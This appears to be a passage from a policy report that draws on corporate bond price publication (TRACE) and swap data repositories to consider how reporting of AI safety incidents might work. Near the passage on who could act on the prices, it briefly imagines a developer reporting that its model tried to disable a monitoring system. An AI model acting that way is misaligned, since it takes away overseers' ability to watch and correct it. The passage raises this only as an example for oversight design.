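The table gives this estimate for each trade size, first against the paired bonds and then against a wider group of 2,997 unpublished BBB bonds. Figures in italics are too small to distinguish from chance.

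| Face value of trade | Change in spread per $100, against paired bonds | Change in spread per $100, against wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | +$0.43 | −$0.28 |
| $11,000 to $20,000 | *−$0.06* | −$0.67 |
| $21,000 to $50,000 | −$0.35 | −$0.70 |
| $51,000 to $100,000 | −$0.55 | −$0.72 |
| $101,000 to $250,000 | −$0.38 | −$0.40 |
| $251,000 to $1 million | *−$0.04* | *−$0.14* |
| More than $1 million | *−$0.05* | *−$0.02* |

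Publication did little for the largest trades, probably because big institutions already knew what bonds were worth. The results for the smallest trades conflict. A second method, which compared each trade with a dealer's quote from the previous evening, found that the smallest trades had the biggest saving, $0.60 per $100. Goldstein and colleagues could think of no good reason why small investors would pay more once they could see prices.

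The $0.55 estimate is less certain than the random draw suggests. It rests on only 379 resales of the published bonds and 282 resales of their partners. The published bonds also started with a spread of $1.47, twice their partners' $0.73. A spread that is high by chance tends to fall on its own, so the true effect may be smaller. The direction is more reliable, since costs for mid-sized trades fell relative to both comparison groups and by both methods.

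Publication had no clear effect on the amount of trading, which fell by roughly 30 to 40 per cent in both published and unpublished bonds. It also didn't change trading costs for the 30 rarely traded bonds. The last published price of such a bond could be weeks old, and so of little help in bargaining.

### Studies of the whole market

The trial covered one credit rating, so its results might not hold for bonds with other ratings. *Corporate Bond Market Transparency and Transaction Costs* (Edwards, Harris and Piwowar, 2005) analysed about 6.6 million trades from 2003 in 16,746 bonds of all ratings. Buying and then selling $20,000 of bonds cost an investor 1.38 per cent on average, or $276, compared with less than $80 for the same amount of shares.

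They estimated that publishing prices saved customers about 5 basis points (0.05 per cent) on each purchase or sale. In 2003, investors traded about $2 trillion of bonds whose prices were not published, so publishing all those prices would save about $1 billion a year. They considered this a minimum because most small investors could not yet get the latest prices from their brokers. The final version of the paper (2007) used two years of trades and again found that costs fell when prices were published.

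On a $100,000 purchase and later sale, 5 basis points each way comes to $100, much less than the $550 in the trial. Some of the gap is because the market-wide figure averages many kinds of bonds and trades, including large trades that gained little.

Neither study could measure what happened when TRACE began, because nobody had collected complete trade data before July 2002. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2005) instead used large institutional investors' trades from before and after that date. Trading costs fell by about 50 per cent for bonds with published prices and by about 20 per cent for the others. Large dealers also lost market share.

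Bessembinder and his co-authors explain the 20 per cent as a spillover, since the published price of one bond helps investors value similar ones, but the data cannot distinguish this from two other explanations. Costs may have been falling everywhere, or dealers may have charged less because a regulator could now see all their trades. The latter would mean that reporting had an effect even without publication.

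Asquith and his co-authors re-examined insurance companies' trades, the kind of data Bessembinder's team had used, and found no sign that the first stage of publication reduced costs. But they compared bonds whose trades were published with bonds whose trades were not, and a spillover would shrink the difference between the two groups. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, but the effect of the first stage remains uncertain.

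Asquith and colleagues have the most complete evidence on the later stages. They compared trading in the 90 days before and after each stage, and included the small and high-yield issues that earlier studies had missed. The average cost of a round trip fell by $241, or 18.5 per cent. In the last group, which was mostly high-yield, it fell by $924, or 22.9 per cent.

Prices also became more consistent. Dealers may charge different customers quite different prices for the same bond on the same day. In the last group, the standard deviation of a bond's prices within a day fell from $0.55 to $0.48 per $100, and the fall remained significant after comparison with other bonds. This measure is useful because it covers 97 per cent of trades, whereas only about 37 per cent are part of a round trip.

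The savings in the last group seem to contradict the trial, which found no benefit for bonds that traded about as rarely, roughly once every three days. One likely reason for the difference is that the trial had only 30 such bonds, too few to reveal a moderate effect. Another is that investors can roughly price a safe bond from the yield on government debt, but this works badly for a high-yield bond, so a recent price is more useful, even if it is several days old.

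### The dealers' objection

The Bond Market Association, which represented dealers, warned that publishing trades would damage liquidity, the ease with which investors can buy or sell without moving the price. If a dealer buys $10 million of a rarely traded bond from a pension fund and everyone can see the trade, other buyers know the dealer needs to sell and offer less. The dealer will then pay the pension fund less next time, or refuse to buy. Dealers also argued that wide spreads covered the cost of holding bonds that sold slowly.

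The NASD partly accommodated them. Besides hiding the size of large trades, it delayed publication of trades over $1 million in rarely traded high-yield bonds by two or four business days. It ended the delays in January 2006.

One result that appears to support the dealers strongly comes mostly from a rise in trading among the comparison bonds. Asquith and his co-authors state in their abstract that publication reduced the number of trades in the last group by an estimated 71.1 per cent. Bonds in that group traded 0.332 times a day before publication and 0.315 times afterwards, a fall of 5 per cent. Some of the comparison bonds were giant issues that traded about 15 times a day, so even a modest rise in their trading exceeds all the trading in a bond that changes hands once every three days.

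The effect disappears when the giant issues are left out of the comparison. It survives two other checks, one allowing for different trends and one matching bonds by size and age, but both include the giant issues. Even under the main method, the total value traded did not fall significantly. The estimated loss was concentrated in trades under $100,000, which supporters of TRACE had expected to increase. The results therefore rule out the predicted boom in small trades, but they are weak evidence that trading collapsed.

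In *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market*, Bessembinder and Maxwell reported that almost all the dealers they surveyed nevertheless felt that their business had become harder. They concluded that trading became cheaper, but that dealers also offered fewer and poorer services. Studies of trading costs can easily miss this kind of harm because they use completed trades and have no record of a customer whom every dealer turned away.

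Dealers also had a financial reason to dislike publication. Asquith and his co-authors estimated that it saved traders about $600 million a year and cost dealers a similar amount in revenue. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making* (2021) found that dealers' average profits on bond trades fell by about 24 per cent, but also that dealers traded with more partners and that volume rose, which is evidence against a general retreat by dealers.

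More recent European evidence is less favourable. Meli, Todorova and Diaz (2024), in *Rethinking Transparency*, found that publication raised the cost of trading corporate bonds. Dealers more often acted as agents, finding a buyer before committing themselves, instead of buying the bonds with their own money. The three researchers work for Barclays, a large bond dealer, so they have an interest in the answer. Their explanation is still plausible, and it implies that publication does most harm when bonds are expensive for dealers to hold.

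American regulators used the early results. The NASD had made wider publication of trade reports depend on studies of its effects, and it approved publication for almost all bonds in April 2004, two months after the trial's data ended. Annette Nazareth, then the director of market regulation at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said that year that two commissioned studies had found no significant evidence of harm, although neither was large enough to answer every concern. The sequence resembles the one that supporters of reporting-first oversight want, but the decision only expanded publication and did not limit what dealers could charge or which bonds they could sell.

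### How researchers got the data and corrected it

The first people to study the complete reports had ties to the regulators. The NASD commissioned Goldstein's team. Edwards and Piwowar were economists at the SEC, and Harris had been its chief economist during much of their work. Other researchers could not check the results on the same data because the comparisons depended on trades that the NASD kept private.

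FINRA released a historical file in March 2010 that included the unpublished trades from 2002 onwards. In February 2017 it added an anonymous code for each dealer, which lets researchers follow a bond as one dealer buys and resells it. Asquith's team needed these codes to calculate the cost of round trips in the 2019 paper, whose first version dates from 2013. Outsiders therefore waited almost eight years for the unpublished trades and almost fifteen for a way to tell dealers apart.

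The raw reports contained many mistakes. Some prices were wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. Some dealers entered the face value of a trade instead of the number of bonds, so a trade of 100 bonds was recorded as 100,000. The system warned dealers when a price looked odd, but they could override the warning. Trades between dealers also appeared twice because both sides had to report them.

These problems greatly inflated the apparent size of the market. Dealers filed 8.7 million reports in 2003, worth $9.4 trillion. After Edwards and colleagues cleaned the data, 6.6 million trades worth $5.0 trillion remained. Most of the discarded reports were duplicates, while most of the lost value came from trades that dealers had later corrected.

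Researchers could fix many of the errors because bond trades are alike. Goldstein's team compared each price with the bond's median price for the month. If a price was more than 50 per cent above the median, they divided it by 10 or 100, whichever brought it closer. They spotted some false quantities because the reported trade was larger than the entire bond issue. The finance researcher Jens Dick-Nielsen later studied the errors themselves and worked out how to remove them.

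### Who could act on the prices

Publishing trade prices probably reduced trading costs by improving customers' bargaining position. An investor who can see that a bond has just sold for $98 can refuse to pay $100. But *Corporate Bond Market Transparency* (2010) notes that the early studies only speculated about the cause. Trading might also have become cheaper because it concentrated in fewer places.

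FINRA's *TRACE Independent Academic Studies* lists a paper by Cici, Gibson and Merrick, who found that mutual funds valued their bonds more precisely as publication of trade prices expanded. Brugler, Comerton-Forde and Martin (2022), in *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs*, found that companies could also borrow more cheaply. The extra interest investors demanded on a typical new bond, over a safer benchmark, fell by 14 basis points from an average of 144. A company borrowing $200 million would save $280,000 a year.

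Prices are of limited use to people who cannot easily act on them. Harris (2015), in *Transaction Costs, Trade Throughs, and Riskless Principal Trading in Corporate Bond Markets*, found that small investors still paid average transaction costs of 0.85 per cent, or $170 on a $20,000 trade. In 43 per cent of trades, a better price was available on an electronic trading venue.

AI safety reports have no obvious equivalent to the investor who refuses to pay $100. If a developer reports that its model tried to disable a monitoring system, a customer may not know how serious this is, and may not be the person at risk. Another developer could check its own models for the same fault, and an insurer could raise its premium, but each would first have to interpret the report. The government might have to act before the public was any safer. Investors benefited from published bond prices without further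 government action, so the success of TRACE is little evidence of whether officials would turn an archive of incidents into good rules.

One effect of TRACE may carry over to AI more directly. *The Effect of Market Transparency on Corporate Disclosure* found that companies told investors more about their prospects once their bond prices became public, especially when the news was bad. The same pattern held for companies whose bonds were randomly chosen for the 2003 trial. Managers had less to gain from silence when the market price already revealed part of what they knew. In AI, published results from independent testers might put similar pressure on developers, weakening the incentive to stay silent that Dye described.

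That pressure depends on publication. The best estimates from TRACE compare trade reports the public could see with those only the regulator could see, so they measure the value of publishing rather than of reporting itself. A confidential registry of AI models, like the one McKernon and colleagues proposed, would resemble the arrangement for the comparison bonds, whose trades dealers reported but investors never saw.

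## Swap data repositories: audits of what was reported

Swap repositories are a better test of reporting on its own than TRACE is, because most of their data goes only to regulators. Supervisors have also been checking that data for more than a decade, so there is evidence on whether firms report accurately. The first American reports were so poor that the regulator could not use them. European reports have improved a lot, but at the end of 2025 about one in ten still had no matching report from the other party to the trade.

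### How a swap report reaches a regulator

In the EU, a 2012 law called the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires firms to report their swaps. When two firms agree a swap, each must report it to a repository of its choice within one business day, and must report again when the contract changes or ends. Banks and other large users must also update the contract's value every day. A firm may ask someone else, such as its bank, to file for it.

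The repository first checks that the firm has filled in the required fields in the right format, and rejects the report if not. It then looks for the other party's report and compares the two. Regulators receive one file of all the day's activity and another of every contract still open that evening. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the repositories, and national authorities supervise the reporting firms, of which ESMA counted 184,000. According to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), the file of open contracts held about 35 million records on an average day in 2025, and 53 million new or updated records arrived daily.

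The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates most American swaps. Its *Review of Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2014) explains that the Dodd-Frank Act requires every American swap to be reported, including those that go through a clearing house. The CFTC's rules create two streams of data, which the law firm Cadwalader describes as anonymous real-time reporting to the public and more detailed reporting for regulators.

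Only one party to an American swap, usually the dealer, has to report it. This halves the number of reports, and a dealer is more likely than its customers to have the systems to report. But regulators have no second report to check the first against.

### Comparing two reports of one swap

Suppose Bank A and Bank B agree a swap on €50 million. The repository first tries to pair their reports by looking for two with the same parties and transaction identifier, a code that both banks should use for that swap. It then matches the pair by comparing the amount, dates and other terms. The table shows how this can go wrong.

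| Bank A reports | Bank B reports | Result of the comparison | What the database seems to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code X1, €50 million | Code X1, €50 million | A pair that matches | One swap of €50 million |
| Code X1, €50 million | Code Y9, €50 million | No pair | Two swaps, worth €100 million together |
| Code X1, €50 million | Code X1, €500 million | A pair with different amounts | One swap of either €50 million or €500 million |
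| Code X1, €50 million | Nothing | No pair | One swap of €50 million |
| Code X1, €500 million (a mistake) | Nothing, because only A has to report | No comparison possible | One swap of €500 million |

When the codes differ, a regulator adding up the market's exposure counts the same swap twice. When the amounts differ, the regulator knows that one bank is wrong but has to ask which. An unpaired report could mean either that Bank B used the wrong code or that it never reported the swap. ESMA can partly tell these apart by checking whether Bank B has reported any open swaps with Bank A.

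The last row shows the American arrangement. Bank A's mistake there is as big as Bank B's in the third row, but it isn't visible in the record.

Matching reports can both be wrong. If Bank B had asked Bank A to file for both of them, the same mistake would appear in both reports, and they would still match. Error rates also usually count every contract equally, so a missing report on a large swap affects them no more than one on a small swap. More fundamentally, these audits measure whether data are complete and consistent, not whether supervisors learned anything useful from them.

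### The first American reports

Dealers began reporting interest rate swaps and swaps on credit indices around the start of 2013. That March, Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, called the data "not usable in its current form". The rules had listed what firms must report but not the format, so more than 70 dealers used the formats of their own internal systems (O'Malia, 2013, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*). Each swap had over 1,000 fields, which left the agency with up to 70,000 combinations of dealer and field to interpret. Firms also left many of the fields blank.

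The CFTC's own technology was also inadequate. The agency was receiving data on only thousands of swaps a day, but none of its programs could load the data without crashing. Staff told O'Malia that they could not find the "London Whale" in the files. This was the nickname of a JPMorgan trader whose huge positions in credit derivatives cost the bank about $6 billion in 2012. The repositories should have revealed such positions.

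Little had changed a year later. According to *Disruptive Data* (O'Malia, 2014), staff who wanted to examine a swap had to visit each of the four repositories' websites, request a report and scroll through as many as 200 columns. The agency had no single database of swaps, and two economists worked full time to produce its weekly summary of the market.

O'Malia thought the CFTC had rushed its rules under Dodd-Frank, so he had a reason to stress their failures, but others described the same problems. In January 2014 the agency set up a team to review the reporting rules. *Swaps Reporting Hindered by Data Quality* (Flanagan, 2014) quotes a consultant who found the data too fragmented for meaningful analysis. After leaving the CFTC to run the derivatives industry's trade association, O'Malia said that firms' compliance was high but that regulators made relatively little use of the data (Profit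 & Loss, *Solving the Big Problem with Big Data*, 2014).

Government auditors added little evidence on whether the reports were accurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reviewed the reporting rule in January 2012, before dealers had filed anything under it. GAO's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2012) made a legal judgement that the rule's text put the law's requirements into effect. The CFTC's inspector general later criticised the agency's data handling as costly and error-prone, but that criticism concerned an internal surveillance system, not the swap repositories, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Inspector General Urges Agency to Address Deficiencies in Data Governance Program*.

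### Commodity swaps

Swaps on oil, gas, electricity and crops were especially hard to report in a standard way. An interest rate swap consists mostly of an amount, two rates and some dates, whereas a gas swap may also depend on a particular pipeline, delivery point and season. The CFTC seems to have expected difficulties. Its *Position Reports for Physical Commodity Swaps* (2010) proposed that clearing houses and dealers file separate reports on their commodity positions until the agency found that repositories could process such data well enough for it to enforce position limits.

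Commodity data got worse over more than four years of reporting, according to DeFrancesco's *Beware the Commodity Swap Data Swamp*. A managing director at an American dealer called the data "completely unusable", and a former general counsel of the CFTC admitted that they had not met expectations. Some people in the market blamed the CFTC, while others blamed repositories that resisted working together. Energy companies also complained, and *Energy industry blasts ‘unusable’ CFTC commodity swap data* attributes the failure to the great variety of contracts and the lack of coordination between repositories. These are complaints from traders, who wanted usable prices, so they are weaker evidence than an error rate would be.

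When the CFTC tried to standardise the reporting fields, commodity firms objected that some contracts would not fit (Energy Risk's *CFTC takes steps to clean up ‘garbage’ swaps data*). The objection was reasonable, because a rigid form can force a firm to misdescribe an unusual contract. But a form loose enough to fit every contract produces records that nobody can aggregate. AI evaluations have no common standard, so they are probably closer to gas swaps than to interest rate swaps in how hard they are to standardise.

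### European error rates before the 2024 revision

EU firms began reporting in February 2014. At first the repositories hardly checked what they received, and they passed it to regulators in various formats. ESMA introduced compulsory validation rules in 2014 and 2015 and a common format for the files sent to regulators in 2017. It published its first full report on data quality in April 2021.

ESMA (2021) announced that about 47 per cent of open contracts were still unpaired, although firms had by then been reporting for seven years. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021), which also covers reports on securities loans, shows that in early 2021 about 7 per cent of daily reports arrived late. It also shows that on a typical day in 2020, between 3.2 and 3.7 million open contracts, or 8 to 9 per cent of those that should have had two reports, involved a party that had reported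 no contracts at all with the other. That share is far below 47 per cent, so most unpaired contracts probably had another cause, and mismatched codes would explain many of them.

The estimate of missing reports has errors in both directions. It misses swaps that neither party reported, and it leaves out a firm that reported one swap with a counterparty but omitted 99 others. It also includes cases in which the second firm had no duty to report, because some firms reported more than the law required and countries defined derivatives differently.

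Valuations were often out of date. Between 4 and 11 million open contracts, depending on the day, had not been revalued for more than a month, and hundreds of thousands had last been valued between 2015 and 2018. Some of these contracts had probably ended years before without anyone telling the repository, so regulators could be adding up exposures that no longer existed. In the data for the end of December 2019, 748 contracts had valuation dates in 2020.

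In the summer of 2020, one firm's mistakes inflated the number of open equity contracts at one repository for more than two months. ESMA sends national supervisors lists of suspicious figures, such as contracts apparently worth more than €100 billion. Between August and December 2020, it flagged 2,309 such figures in 25 notices and received replies to 13 of the notices. Firms corrected several of the figures but confirmed that others were right.

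That last result shows why swaps are harder to clean than bond trades. Goldstein's team could correct a bond price by comparing it with other prices for the same bond, but an enormous swap may be real. Agostoni, Calabrese and colleagues at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, describe the same difficulty as users of the data in *A small step for EMIR, a giant leap for transparency*. Software can find outliers, but an expert has to decide whether a jump in a bank's exposure is a real danger or a typing error. Mistakes that follow a pattern are the easiest to handle, while the worst come from a small group of "chaotic entities" whose reported values swing wildly for no visible reason.

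ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2021* (2022) found some improvement. About 60 per cent of reports were now paired with the counterparty's report, and late reports stayed below 10 per cent. More than 20 per cent of contracts still lacked the required daily valuation. Repositories rejected only about 2 per cent of reports, so most of the unpaired reports had passed the format checks. A report can pass these checks even if the firm and its counterparty used different codes.

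The estimated share of missing reports fell sharply in 2021, to below 5 per cent, but ESMA attributed the drop to Brexit. British firms no longer had to report in the EU, so a swap between a French bank and a British one now produced one EU report instead of two. If the French bank forgot to file, no British report would reveal the gap. Measured error rates can therefore fall because errors have become harder to detect, so low rates are suspect in any system with only one reporter.

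### Why the errors lasted

Regulators left the format open partly because the industry wanted them to. An executive at one American repository told Profit & Loss that the CFTC had received a lot of feedback that it should not be too prescriptive and should let the market work out how to send the data. As a result, firms could report the same deal differently without breaking any rule. A "butterfly" trade, for instance, combines three interest rate swaps of different lengths at a single price. Some trading platforms reported it as one transaction and others as three. Flanagan's consultants described banks trying to fit 20 varieties of interest rate swap into one template.

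Competition between repositories made this worse. The four American repositories used different systems and checks. They also had a commercial reason to be lenient, because the firms that paid for their services could switch to another repository. In Europe, ESMA found in 2021 that repositories sometimes disagreed even about how many contracts they were comparing with one another.

A deeper cause may be that reporting firms did not need the data. A bank manages its risks with its own records, so a wrong number in the repository does not harm it unless a supervisor notices. Agostoni and colleagues blame the persistent errors on reporting firms, including clearing houses and large financial institutions, which they say show limited commitment to checking data before sending it. ESMA has urged firms to use the reported data in their own risk management, which would give them a reason to get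 the numbers right. TRACE data also had errors, but investors and rival dealers looked at its prices every day.

Corrections were also slow. A user at the ECB who spotted a mistake had to report it to ESMA, which passed the complaint to the relevant one of 27 national supervisors, which then contacted the firm. Agostoni and colleagues describe long delays in this process, with more than 100 authorities using the data. A small AI archive could avoid much of that delay if its staff could question developers directly.

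### Common identifiers and rewritten rules

Regulators gradually introduced three codes to solve the problems in the worked example. The legal entity identifier is a unique code for a firm, so a computer can tell that "Bank A" and "Bank A plc, London" are the same firm. The unique transaction identifier is the code that Bank A and Bank B should have shared. The unique product identifier describes the type of contract, so an analyst can collect all swaps of one kind even if banks name them differently.

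American swap reports required a firm identifier from early on, although the CFTC had to use an interim version while other countries agreed on a global one. Product and transaction codes took longer. In March 2014, more than a year after reporting began, CFTC staff had only just held their first meeting on product codes and were still discussing a global transaction code with other regulators. Berner, Doyle and Lamar (2020), in *The Data Reporting Challenge*, were still urging American regulators to speed up work on common standards. Agostoni and colleagues point out that there is still no code for a pool of collateral, the assets one party hands over in case it cannot pay, so regulators cannot reliably tell which swaps a given pool protects.

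Standardising a few fields at a time brought some early success. In August 2013 the CFTC's staff issued guidance on 30 fields for credit default swaps. By late 2014, an executive at one repository said the agency could combine credit swap data from all four repositories and produce reports from it.

A complete rewrite of the American reporting rules took effect in December 2022 and standardized the fields' definitions and formats. One part of it, the CFTC's *Certain Swap Data Repository and Data Reporting Requirements* (2020), added new duties to verify swap data and correct errors. Dealers now have to compare the repository's records with their own at regular intervals. This partly makes up for the lack of a second report, since it can catch swaps that were lost or garbled on the way to the repository. It is less likely to catch errors that come from a dealer misunderstanding the rules,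 because the dealer's own records may contain the same errors. The CFTC does not publish yearly error rates as ESMA does, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the rewrite achieved.

The EU's revision took effect in April 2024. It introduced the product code for contracts that had no existing security code, and required firms and repositories to use one standard electronic format throughout. *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats*, by Cappitech, which sells reporting software, notes that repositories rejected 20 per cent of records at the start. The rate later settled between 1 and 2.5 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent before the change. Firms also had to update about 12 million older contracts to the new standard, and by February 2025 only 2 per cent of these still needed updating.

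### Error rates since the revision

At first the other indicators were much worse than the rejection rate. According to *ESMA's 2024 Data Quality Report* by DTCC, a company that runs repositories, most of them were between 10 and 20 per cent, above ESMA's threshold of 5 per cent. ESMA's report of May 2026 shows large improvements by the end of 2025. The table gives the approximate share of records with each problem.

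| Problem | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Report has no pair | 30% | 10–12% |
| Parties disagree on the number of open trades | 30% | 10–12% |
| Parties disagree on the number of new trades | 50% | Under 20% |
| Valuation out of date | 25% | Under 5% |
| Maturity date missing or abnormal | 11% | 2% |

The share of missing valuations rose to more than 25 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, then fell to about 10 per cent, which ESMA still considers too high.

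The table somewhat overstates the long-term gain because its mid-2024 figures come from only a few months after a difficult changeover. A comparison with 2021, when about 40 per cent of reports had no pair, avoids that problem, although ESMA may not have calculated the two figures the same way. The improvement is still too large to dismiss. But with 35 million open records, a rate of 10 per cent leaves about 3.5 million without a pair. The ECB told ESMA that poor data remained a significant obstacle to its work on financial stability.

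Before the revision took effect, Agostoni and colleagues blamed firms' carelessness rather than the reporting rules. The rapid fall in errors under a stricter format suggests that the researchers underestimated how much the rules mattered. However, supervisors were also pressing firms at the time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the format.

Supervisors applied that pressure mostly by contacting firms repeatedly. In the latest round, 18 national supervisors approached 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, firms had cut the number of misreported contracts by at least half for 149 of these problems, or 65 per cent. In earlier rounds, about 65 per cent of the firms approached in 2019 over missing valuations had improved a year later, and around half of those approached in 2020 had improved significantly.

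ESMA credits its follow-up for much of this improvement, but it had no comparison group. In the earlier rounds, supervisors chose the worst performers, some of which would have improved anyway. In the latest round, several error rates fell by more than half across the market, so a firm that halved its errors may only have matched the market. But the 86 firms may themselves have caused much of the market-wide fall, in which case the follow-up worked well.

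Fines probably played a small part in Europe. National authorities imposed one fine for breaking the EMIR reporting duty in 2024, for €90,000. Fines in 2023 totalled €342,705. Fines on this scale are a very weak threat to the 184,000 reporting firms.

In 2019 ESMA also reviewed the work of five national authorities and its own supervision of repositories, and found mixed results (ESMA, 2024). The follow-up found lasting improvements at all five authorities and fewer disagreements between parties about their open contracts, according to Global Trading's *ESMA*. ESMA helps to write the reporting rules, supervises the repositories and publishes the error rates, so it has an interest in showing progress. The ECB's complaint about data quality is a useful check on ESMA's account because it comes from people who have to work with the reports.

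## What regulators saw in the data when markets broke down

Flawed trade records may still be worth collecting if they help officials see a crisis coming or cope with one that has started. Donahue (2011), chief executive of the repository company DTCC, testified that full records would have alerted regulators to AIG's positions early enough for them to act. By the time he testified, 19 regulators could look up positions through DTCC's online portal.

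There was already some evidence that records could help once a crisis had begun. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the bill for credit default swaps on its debt was rumoured to be more than $400 billion, according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication. Estimates that high included contracts that cancelled each other out. A bank that had sold $10 million of protection on Lehman and bought $10 million from someone else owed nothing overall. DTCC used its records to cancel out these offsetting contracts, and sellers paid about $5.2 billion. Everyone knew what they needed to find out, and one database held most of the relevant contracts.

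### The London Whale, 2012

The "London Whale" affair tested whether fairly good data would give early warning. American law did not yet require dealers to report credit default swaps, but the dealers had agreed to register them with DTCC. By the end of 2012 DTCC held records of more than 98 per cent of credit default swaps traded globally, according to its *Data and Repository Services*. Banks used these records to work out what they owed one another, so they had a reason to keep them accurate. DTCC published weekly totals for the market and let regulators see who held what.

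In early 2012 Bruno Iksil, the JPMorgan trader known as the London Whale, sold huge amounts of protection on an index of 121 North American companies. The total value of contracts on the index grew by more than 50 per cent in three months, according to the CFA Institute (2012), an association of investment professionals. He sold so much that protection became cheaper to buy through the index than separately for each company. At one point, protection on $10 million of bonds cost $121,000 through the index and $131,000 company by company.

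Four hedge fund managers and dealers said JPMorgan's trades were big enough to move indexes, and Bloomberg first reported the story on 5 April 2012 (Treasury & Risk's *JPMorgan Trader Iksil Fuels Debate* (2012)). On 10 May JPMorgan announced a loss of about $2 billion, a third of the eventual total. The *Financial Times* blog FT Alphaville plotted the growth of the index from DTCC's public figures and was baffled that regulators had not spotted the position earlier, according to *Is J.P. Morgan In The Process Of Unwinding Its Massive IG9 Trade?* (2012).

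Regulators had usable data on the same market and had been studying it. A CFTC memo of 16 March 2012, *Information regarding activities and positions of participants*, describes SEC staff's analysis of trades and positions in credit index swaps, based on DTCC's records. But the trades were from 2011, so the analysis did not cover the months when Iksil's position grew fastest. The two agencies were then deciding which firms to regulate as swap dealers, and the analysis probably served that purpose.

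JPMorgan's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had a more direct source of information. A US Senate inquiry found in 2013 that the bank's credit portfolio had tripled to $157 billion in three months and had broken the bank's own risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The supervisor had failed to investigate, and more complete swap records would not have solved that problem.

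Reporting became mandatory after the losses, and at first it produced worse data than the voluntary system had. O'Malia was referring to these new files when he complained that staff could not find the Whale, even though they already knew which bank, trader and index to look for.

### Archegos, 2021

Archegos Capital Management invested the private fortune of Bill Hwang, an American investor. It used total return swaps, in which a bank usually buys shares and passes the gains and losses to its client. The client puts down only a deposit, called initial margin. If the deposit is 20 per cent, a client with $100 million can bet on $500 million of shares. Archegos built up bets of around six times its capital, mostly on a few technology stocks.

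Some of those stocks fell sharply in the week of 22 March 2021. Archegos could not pay what it owed, so the banks sold the shares they held against the swaps, which pushed prices down further. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

American regulators had very little data on Archegos. It was a family office, a firm that manages one family's money, so it did not have to file the reports that hedge funds do. Investors who own more than 5 per cent of a company must disclose their stake publicly, but swaps did not count towards that threshold. Banks did not have to report swaps on single stocks until November 2021.

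European regulators did have records of these swaps, because the EU required banks to report them. ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) traced hundreds of Archegos trades with eight EU counterparties. Archegos's recorded exposure rose by about 365 per cent between mid-January and mid-March 2021. On 26 February, a month before the collapse, five stocks made up 80 per cent of its bets on rising prices. ESMA concludes that there were warning signs two months ahead and that supervisors could use such data to monitor similar risks.

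That conclusion overstates how useful the data were, for two reasons. ESMA already knew to look for Archegos, whereas a supervisor in February 2021 would have had to pick it out of a huge number of firms. The EU also held only part of the record. Archegos had traded mainly through British banks, which stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020, so its total recorded exposure dropped at the start of 2021, just before the firm's steepest growth. In one stock, the European records showed a position worth a little over 3 per cent of the freely traded shares. The SEC later said that Archegos, counting its swaps, had held more than half the shares of five companies.

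The Bank of England's *Shining a light on hidden leverage* describes a way to search for risky firms without knowing their names in advance. Analysts compare the size of each firm's swap positions with their growth over three months, then check whether any large and fast-growing firm has spread its positions across several banks. Archegos would probably have stood out in complete data, but so would many harmless firms. In an invented example where five of 10,000 funds are dangerous and the method flags four of them along with 2 per cent of the safe ones, supervisors would have to investigate about 204 funds to find those four. They could manage that workload if they had enough staff and the authority to demand answers.

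The banks had the most to lose, and each could see only its own trades with Archegos. Risk.net's *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022) reports that risk officers at financial firms doubted regulators' data would prevent a repeat. ESMA acknowledges that banks needed to know about one another's positions to set fully adequate deposits. If supervisors had told each bank Archegos's total exposure, even without naming the other banks, some might have asked for larger deposits.

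Credit Suisse, however, had been careless with what it did know. In 2019 the average deposit on its Archegos swaps fell from 20 per cent to 7.5 per cent, low enough for $100 million to support bets of $1.3 billion. International standards set a minimum deposit of 15 per cent on swaps like these, but they were still being phased in and did not yet cover Archegos. That minimum would have given Credit Suisse twice the protection, even if nobody had noticed the danger. In this case a substantive rule would probably have done more good than another report.

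### The London nickel market, 2022

In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) lacked records it needed to oversee nickel trading. Traders had built up large bets that the price of nickel would fall, the biggest of which belonged to Tsingshan, a Chinese producer. The exchange could not see many of these bets because they were private contracts with banks.

The private contracts still affected prices on the exchange. Suppose a producer bets on a lower price through a contract with a bank, and the bank offsets its risk by selling nickel on the LME. If the price rises, the bank has to pay cash to the exchange's clearing house and demands cash from the producer. If the producer does not pay, the bank may buy nickel to close its position on the exchange, which raises the price further.

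Russia's invasion of Ukraine set off such a spiral by raising fears about supply. By 7 March some of the biggest holders of these bets were missing payments to their banks, according to an independent review by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (quoted in Recycling Today's *LME nickel report finds outsized positions involved*). Each bank knew which of its own clients had failed to pay, but the exchange had no full list. On 8 March the price doubled to more than $100,000 a tonne within hours. The LME cancelled that day's nickel trades and suspended the market (Reuters' *LME to decide nickel reforms by end of first quarter*).

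The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the exchange, later concluded that the interaction between private trades and the LME was the largest driver of the price swings. In a ruling quoted in Fastmarkets' *Accountability still in question over LME nickel saga*, the FCA wrote that the LME "had no way of knowing" whether the spiral would continue when trading reopened. This explanation was convenient for the exchange, which was facing lawsuits over the cancelled trades. But the FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million in 2025 for weak controls. Fastmarkets adds that the exchange's team in Asia could see prices on its screens but was too inexperienced to recognise that the market was becoming disorderly.

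British law already required UK banks to report these private contracts to trade repositories, which the FCA could access. Some of the missing information was therefore probably available to the regulator while the exchange was deciding whether to stop trading. The exchange could have used it quickly, because an exchange can raise deposits, limit positions or question a member. The value of an archive therefore depends on who can read it as well as what it contains, since the organisation best placed to act may not have access.

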